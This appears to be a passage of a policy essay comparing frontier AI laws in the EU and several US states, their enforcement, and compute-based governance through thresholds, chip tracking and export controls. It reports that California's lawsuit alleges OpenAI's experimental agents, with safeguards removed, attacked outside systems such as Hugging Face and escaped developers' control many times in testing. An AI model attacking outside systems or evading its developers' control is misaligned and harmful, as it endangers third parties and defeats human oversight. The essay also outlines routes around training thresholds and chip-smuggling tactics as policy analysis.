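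This improves significantly on outside review that a company arranges itself and can later abandon. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework section, which lets the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The auditor can recommend better compliance procedures but cannot require a stricter threshold.

### How the European rules differ

The EU's AI Act puts more weight on safety measures themselves. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk at a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, and these duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

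A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories write a framework, define which levels of risk they will accept, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time of release. Defining acceptable risk comes closer to what Campos wanted from company policies, although the developer still proposes the limit.

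The Act lets the European Commission demand information, test a model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
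| Publish and follow a policy | Signatories of the Code write a framework and follow it | Yes | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Report incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No yearly audit, but the Commission can test models | No | No | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Permission before release | No, but the Commission can require withdrawal | No | No | No |
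| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a reason to seek it because it gave them a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The danger is that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient, while injured people lost some of their ability to sue.

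DLA Piper (2026) reports that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

### When a company's own policy becomes enforceable

The three state laws allow a penalty if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model above a certain threshold until outside experts have tried to break the model's filters. If the company skips the test, the law lets the Attorney General sue, whereas critics could otherwise only complain.

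However, a company can still change its framework, which contains most of what the state laws enforce. The laws require the company to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but they don't provide for the Attorney General to reject the justification. A company could seemingly relax a threshold, release a model that the old version would have held back, and explain the change a few weeks later.

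The company also chooses which promises to put in the enforceable document. Anthropic, for example, keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its responsible scaling policy. A company's lawyers have good reason to keep the enforceable document cautious, because a precise promise creates a much greater risk of a fine than a vague one. Minimum standards would weaken that incentive, because a company could no longer reduce its legal exposure simply by promising less.

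California's maximum fine of $1 million per breach is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue. For a developer with $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent, while the European maximum would be $600 million. Several breaches can bring a larger total fine in California, and a public lawsuit harms a company in other ways. Still, a company that expected to earn $10 million a day from a new model would recover a $1 million fine in under three hours.

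### Who can stop a release

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. This requirement is weaker than a safety licence. The laws list only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people as items for the statement, and neither law lets the state refuse a filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The filings give each state a register of developers, which a later legislature could turn into a licensing system.

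The European Commission has the clearest legal power to get a dangerous model off the market, but it is mainly a power to intervene after release. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem, gather evidence and act. If someone uses the model for an attack in its first week, or if the developer has published the weights, a later recall will not undo the harm.

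US courts can also order a company to stop an activity under laws that aren't specific to AI. The federal government has reportedly been blocking releases too, using the unspecified criteria that ARI described. A statute could give the government the same power, but with published criteria that people could rely on and a right to appeal its decisions.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Four months is too little time to judge how firmly it will use them, so the case for the European rules still rests mainly on their text.

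California does not appear to have sought a penalty from any developer under SB 53, though there has been at least one public allegation of a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. They disagreed about how to interpret the framework, and such disagreements are to be expected when a company writes the rule it must follow.

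The most important lawsuit so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyber incidents that included its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first state lawsuit over the attacks. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provisions, not SB 53. The competition law covers unlawful conduct, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it, but the state did not need a new AI law to sue.

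California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to stronger safeguards and published technical reports. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

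California wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and reach a far higher figure.

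The injunction California wants could matter more than the money, because a court order to develop and test models safely would affect OpenAI's work long before release. Florida's Attorney General asked even more directly for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports.

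These cases weaken the claim that governments can do nothing without a new statute, but they also show why one would help. Nuisance law is very general, and a judge applying it to AI training has to decide what safe testing means with little precedent. Other developers will learn what the law requires only after the case ends, and OpenAI might win. A statute could set the standard beforehand and apply it to every developer at once.

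### The federal position

In late September 2026, leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". A September Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, adds that it covers an external auditor and a board committee.

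The accord contains some of the right institutions, including an external auditor, which neither California nor New York requires. But a company could break its promise and dismiss the auditor without breaking the law, so the accord has the same basic weakness as a responsible scaling policy. Its main contribution is probably political, because companies that have publicly accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that compulsory audits are unworkable.

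Congress has not replaced the accord with binding duties. Reuters reported in mid-November that legislators were debating regulation and that some had proposed mandatory independent security audits for the most powerful models. Other proposals that month concerned the pace of development. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had urged Congress to act, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

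The state laws are not secure either. In 2025, Trump signed an executive order that aimed to block state AI safety legislation. A single federal statute could be better than three state laws if it set stronger duties, and it would give developers one set of rules to learn. If it overrode the state laws but offered only principles, developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they do now.

### Rules aimed at models can go out of date

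A law has to define what it covers, and AI may change faster than legislators can amend the definition. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should cover large AI companies rather than particular models.

Their main example is SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to write safety plans and take reasonable care. A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. After the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. It performs better when it uses more computing power while answering, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics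 and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

Even training compute is hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the compute used in each case, and states could decide differently. SB 53 includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs.

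As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. An office with ten reviewers could assign two to each of five models, but with 200 models each reviewer would have 20, most of them no longer at the frontier.

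The law could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts disagree about how to measure such abilities, which may also appear midway through training. Such a law would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under it.

They suggest covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The company would regularly disclose what it had found in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. The law could also address dangers not tied to a particular model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee. They compare this approach with financial regulation, where a bank's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast it with the regulation of medicines, which regulators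 approve one at a time because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

The state laws focus partly on the company and partly on the model. They use a revenue test to identify large companies, and the frameworks they require must cover internal governance. But the frameworks apply only to frontier models, so they may not cover a small but capable model, even if a large developer built it. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a laboratory can do, and spending would be a better test. A company with $5 billion from investors and no product would not count as large, however powerful its models became.

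Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a company might split itself up to stay below the limit, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating connected companies as one, and the state laws already add affiliates' revenue together. The second is that dangerous abilities will spread to models from much smaller developers, and they admit that they have no very good solution to this. Company-based coverage is a better foundation for frontier law than model-based coverage, but some rule about models seems unavoidable for the second problem, at least where experts agree on what is dangerous.

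### Regulatory capture

Large developers may influence a law for their own benefit. They might welcome duties that smaller rivals cannot afford, or use their access to legislators to weaken their own duties.

The state laws show more signs of weakening. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The analysis attributes the changes to opponents' concerns. New York later cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

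Some of these concessions were reasonable. California also raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spares smaller companies and makes the law less likely to protect the largest ones from competition. Influence over one legislature also did not decide what other states did, since Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped. That is a reason to let several states legislate until there is a strong federal law.

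Auditors can be captured too. Illinois prohibits conditional payment, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired may hesitate to write a harsh report. Federal licensing, as in the Great American AI Act, would help if the government withdrew licences from lenient auditors. It would work better still if the government assigned auditors to companies.

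### Release limits and the benefits of wide access

OpenAI has argued that wide access to AI can make society safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They write that a safer future is one in which power is widely distributed and more people can help society adapt. They compare AI with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws rather than a ban on driving.

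This is a good argument against keeping every powerful model inside a few companies. A hospital or power company can use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair its own systems. But the comparison with cars also supports regulation, since traffic laws are binding. A society can adapt to car accidents because they are frequent and each is relatively small. It would have no comparable chance to learn if a model helped someone start a pandemic. A release limit is easiest to justify for harms of that kind. A regulator could often allow restricted access for defenders before general release.

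### Harm before release

A permit required only at release can't prevent harm that occurs during training or internal use. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that experimental versions then attacked outside systems. A rule that only blocked the models' public release would not have applied to those experiments.

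SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish a release report on a model it uses only internally. But the developer's framework must cover internal use, and the Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential summaries. The state could therefore learn of a danger before release, but the office has no express power to halt internal use. The EU's AI Act also has a gap, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

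ARI's proposed federal law would count internal use as deployment. The principle is sound, but such a rule would be harder to administer than a release permit. A release has a public date, whereas internal use may begin when a few researchers try a half-trained model on their own code, and then grow for months without any event that would obviously require permission.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosure by the company, which avoids the need to identify such an event. The strictest option they describe, without endorsing it, is supervision like that of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection. Inspectors working inside a laboratory could watch internal use grow and intervene before it became dangerous. They would need enough technical knowledge to understand what they saw, and governments would have to compete with developers to hire from the small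 group of people who have it.

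## The case for controlling computing power

Few people have the expertise to judge whether a model is dangerous, but counting chips takes much less expertise. A state that controls a developer's only source of chips can limit what the developer builds, even if the developer works abroad or ignores the law.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling computing power, or compute. The paper argues that compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people), and that very few companies make the hardware.

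Compute is detectable because training uses so much of it. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, 100,000 of them would need more than five weeks for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips are faster, and real runs fall short of the rated speed, but the developer still needs a large building with a lot of electricity and cooling.

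A seller can withhold chips from a particular buyer more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Chips are also easy to measure, since inspectors can count them and each type has a known speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent.

The supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for making the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC relies on to print circuits. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. These shares may have changed since Sastry and colleagues collected the figures, but a new competitor would face high barriers, because the ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

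A government with authority over one of these companies can affect developers worldwide. This reach makes compute governance attractive, but it also gives a few governments power over everyone else's AI. Sastry and colleagues list this centralisation of power among the risks, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Countries denied chips also have a strong reason to build their own, and if they succeed, the controls stop working on them.

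Control over chips is strongest before a model exists. Training takes an enormous number of chips, but one copy of the finished model can run on relatively few, and Sastry and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find every computer running a stolen or published model. They therefore argue that rules on deployment must be combined with rules on development.

### Four uses of compute

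A compute threshold determines which developers or models receive closer scrutiny. It doesn't limit anyone's access to chips.

Reports from cloud providers would give the government a second source of information. Many developers rent their chips, and the provider can measure how much computing power each customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model. If providers had to report very large users, a regulator could learn of a training run that the developer had not disclosed. Reporting would work less well for a company that owns its data centres, since the company would be reporting on itself.

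Export controls determine who can obtain chips. A government can refuse a sale, or approve it on conditions such as better security.

A hard cap forbids training above a set amount of compute, whatever precautions the developer takes. States could adopt one by treaty or as part of a slowdown. Sastry and colleagues describe a physical version that limits connections between chips, so that nobody can combine enough of them for a very large run. Another version would require several parties to approve a risky run before the chips would carry it out.

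If a threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, the developer has to file a report and run some tests, whereas a cap with the same error would stop anyone from building it. A measure that is good enough for setting a threshold may therefore be far too crude for setting a cap.

### How to estimate the compute in a training run

A standard approximation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

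Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

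6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but 36 per cent of the 10²⁶ used in US rules. The same model would cross the US threshold if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens.

The formula counts only parameters that act on each token. Some models contain many specialised parts and use only a few for each token. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. A regulator who knew only the model's total size could therefore overestimate its training compute tenfold.

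A developer knows the design and the amount of data before it starts, so it can make this estimate in advance. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent (at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they know of) and that developers repeat it too often for regulators to measure each time. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. The EU's approach seems safer, because a rule that counts only pre-training will miss a growing share of the total if developers use more computing power in later stages of training.

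### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a chain of imperfect relationships. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. Each step adds uncertainty, so compute is only a crude indicator of risk, and they don't claim that a regulator can tell from a FLOP figure whether a model is dangerous.

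The first step has the best evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the relationship between compute and performance has held over a millionfold range of model sizes, although it may not continue. The report also notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements matched the trend, so better technical scores don't guarantee a proportionate gain in economic value.

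Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter. Developers above a threshold would have to notify the government and test their models, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. A FLOP estimate works well as this filter because it costs almost nothing and is available before training starts. Capability tests could not easily replace it, because they require a model that is at least partly finished, and good tests are expensive.

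The filter also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million for one of 10²⁵. These figures assume a rental price they call optimistic, and exclude staff and earlier experiments. Few university laboratories or start-ups could afford the larger run even at the estimated price.

Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The threshold gives regulators a manageable list of platforms to examine, though it doesn't mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

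Hooker (2024), the main critic, concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that nobody has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over a higher or lower number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A threshold that is too low would overwhelm regulators, and one that is too high would cover almost nothing.

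Hooker also points out that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods can make up for a smaller size, and she expects this trend to continue.

Her examples compare models by number of parameters, which weakens them as evidence against compute thresholds. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as much compute as a large one trained on less. By the formula above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as training one with 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens. Some of the small models' advantage may therefore come from training compute that parameter counts don't measure.

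Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts to cover a certain percentile of the models released that year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a percentile rule could stop covering a dangerous model once newer ones overtook it, even though the model was no safer than before. Developers would also find it harder to predict whether the rule would apply to them.

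Hooker is right that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler largely agree, and their more modest proposal, which uses compute to filter which models get tested, survives her criticism because the tests would correct many of the filter's mistakes. But nobody would have to test a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. A specialised biological model might need very little compute, so regulators would need a separate rule for it. A hard cap is much more vulnerable to Hooker's objections. Heim and Koessler think crude measures should trigger the less burdensome and less definitive requirements, and a ban on training is both burdensome and definitive.

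### How quickly a threshold becomes outdated

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls tenfold after log 10 ÷ log *r* years. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or after about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold.

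The true rate of efficiency improvement is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A literature review by the research institute Epoch AI finds that pre-training efficiency improves several-fold a year, but its author does not trust the exact figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability and obtains a median of about 10-fold a year, with individual estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there is so little data.

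The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels, its author tracks which model has reached that level with the least compute so far, then averages the trends using subjective weights. This kind of estimate depends heavily on the starting point, because later models will look remarkably efficient if the first one to reach a level used compute wastefully. The result may fairly describe how fast others catch up with a leading model but overstate how fast the best training methods improve.

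The last column of the table gives the time until one A100 could supply enough compute by running for a year, which amounts to about 10²² FLOP. That time depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until one A100 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 2.2 |
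| 400-fold | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The last column is an extrapolation, and progress might stop well before a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. But *The Closing Window* is surely right that compute governance would become infeasible if one could. Long before then, governments would have to lower their thresholds and monitor ever smaller clusters.

Some evidence also suggests that efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If this is right, small developers gain less from the same discoveries than large ones, and dangerous capabilities may reach them more slowly than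 the usual figures imply. A cap on compute might also slow measured efficiency gains, because part of those gains came from ever larger training runs.

Cheaper chips also make it hard to set a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning processors. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a given capability about 4.2-fold a year, so one that costs $70 million today would cost $7 million in about 1.6 years. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, because less compute is enough to create danger. But as more developers can afford a given amount of compute, regulators also have a reason to raise the threshold, to avoid examining hundreds of fairly ordinary models. A fixed threshold can't do both, so regulators need the power to change it, and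 probably a second test to identify the models that concern them.

### Ways around a training threshold

A model can perform better when it uses more compute while running, as OpenAI's o1 illustrated, but a training threshold doesn't count that compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the threshold could therefore become as powerful as one above it.

The same paper notes, however, that returns level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra compute, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much would probably waste most of it. The paper suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one for some other systems, but a rule that counted compute during use would depend on what each user does with the model. Cloud reporting might be more helpful, because someone who runs a model on thousands of chips still has to get them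 from somewhere, even if the model took little training.

Distillation is another way around a threshold. A developer uses a large model to produce training material for a smaller one, which can acquire much of the larger model's ability with less computation. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Training takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold even if the regulator counts the synthetic data. This total excludes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model.

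Fine-tuning an existing model is cheaper still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the usual cost at less than 1 per cent of that of pre-training. A rule could add the compute used to train the original model to the compute used to fine-tune it, as the state laws do. But if the original weights are public, the government may never learn who has modified them.

Distributed training makes a run harder to find. A developer could divide the work among several smaller clusters, so that no single site looks suspicious. The total FLOP would stay the same, so the run would still exceed the legal threshold. Developers normally keep their chips together because communication between distant sites makes training less efficient. If they learned to avoid most of that lost efficiency, a regulator looking for huge data centres would miss more of the runs that the law covers.

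### How inspectors could check chips

Sastry and colleagues propose an international chip registry that would record who owns each advanced chip and every later sale. A registry is useful only if its records match the hardware, and smugglers can try to prevent that. The German news report *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*, from dpa-AFX, describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers after sending the real ones to China.

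One way to check a chip's location is for a trusted server to send a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back, so it can't be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. The method fails if someone copies the secret code out of the chip, and it doesn't show who is using the chip or what for.

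In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to use training records to check how chips are used. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random and ask the developer to show which recorded run had produced each fingerprint. They could test the record by repeating short parts of the training.

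Inspectors could keep this manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for an undeclared run and inspectors checked 300, they would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one of the chips used. They could sample only chips they knew about, so the method would need a reliable registry. It would also need fingerprints that the developer could not alter.

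On-chip controls would go further. They could measure how much computing a chip does, prevent it from joining a large cluster or require a digital permission before a large run. Such controls would make a rule work almost like a physical limit, but anyone who broke their security could abuse them or switch them off.

| Method | What it could establish | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
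| Chip registry | Who is supposed to have each chip | Proposed internationally |
| Location software | Where a chip is | Nvidia has announced a requirement for some foreign customers |
| On-site inspection | Whether chips are at the approved site | One option in a pending US bill |
| Training records with chip fingerprints | Whether chips did the work the developer declared | Designed |
| On-chip meters and permissions | How much work chips do, or whether a run may start | Designed |

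Governments are therefore much more likely to succeed in learning where chips are than in verifying what they do. Tracking would help enforce an export ban, but enforcing a training cap would also require proof of what the chips have computed.

### US reporting and export rules

The most direct US reporting duty based on training compute was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to tell the federal government about any ongoing or planned development of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. A separate provision covered the possession of large computing clusters. The state laws use the same figure for models, but they don't appear to require developers to notify the government before each large training run.

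The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any other rule to using chip exports for AI safety. Under it, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, required licences for advanced chips much more widely. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to give companies and countries access to the best US models and large chip clusters if they accepted certain safety and security measures. A government could extend this approach by requiring foreign buyers to accept independent tests or protect their model weights.

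The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never put most of the rule into practice. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. A year later, guidance from BIS (2026) still referred to a policy of not enforcing parts of the rule. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, calls this policy an enforcement pause.

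The same guidance confirmed that a company headquartered in China, or owned by a parent there, still generally needs a US licence to receive advanced chips in any country. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by putting its data centre in Malaysia.

The US relaxed its licensing policy for chip exports to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. More powerful chips remain barred. Baker McKenzie links the change to Trump's plan to allow sales to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The government now collects that share through a tariff, which gives it a financial reason to approve sales it had previously treated as a security risk.

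Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In November the company announced that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. It still had legal permission to sell the chips, so it could presumably resume.

On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened its export rules. Exporters now need licences to ship high-performance chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and data-centre operators with US chips have to check their customers more carefully. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the rules also restrict remote access. Without this restriction, a Chinese developer could rent US chips in another country and train a model without bringing any hardware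 into China.

Export controls don't directly make American models safer, however. An Nvidia customer in California can buy as many chips as it can afford without showing that its safeguards work. The controls may reduce the number of developers able to build dangerous models, and they may give the leading US companies more time to be careful, but they don't require those companies to use it.

### Smuggling and the chip-security bills

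Enforcement has produced several criminal cases but no reliable count of smuggled chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In November 2025 it indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly sending chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was a large Nvidia customer, of diverting chips.

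Senator Mike Rounds's office refers to reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That implies a total of more than $800 million, which covers only the networks that someone discovered. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggested that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If the method proves reliable, it could reveal a breach years after the chips crossed the border, but only for models whose weights are available.

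Congress is considering several responses to chip smuggling. The Senate has passed one of them, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. This seems promising, because large-scale smuggling involves many people who know what is happening, and they could come forward without BIS having to find them first.

Location tracking is the main idea in the Chip Security Act. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalls Nvidia representatives telling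 him privately, though never in writing, that of course they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that the company would require foreign customers that specialise in renting out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though a determined smuggler might still defeat the software.

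The bill leaves the Commerce Department a great deal of choice. In the March version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a security mechanism could be a location signal or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. She is right that predictable visits would be much weaker. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, but it could use only techniques that were feasible on the day the bill became law. That limit could prevent it from requiring a better method developed a few months later.

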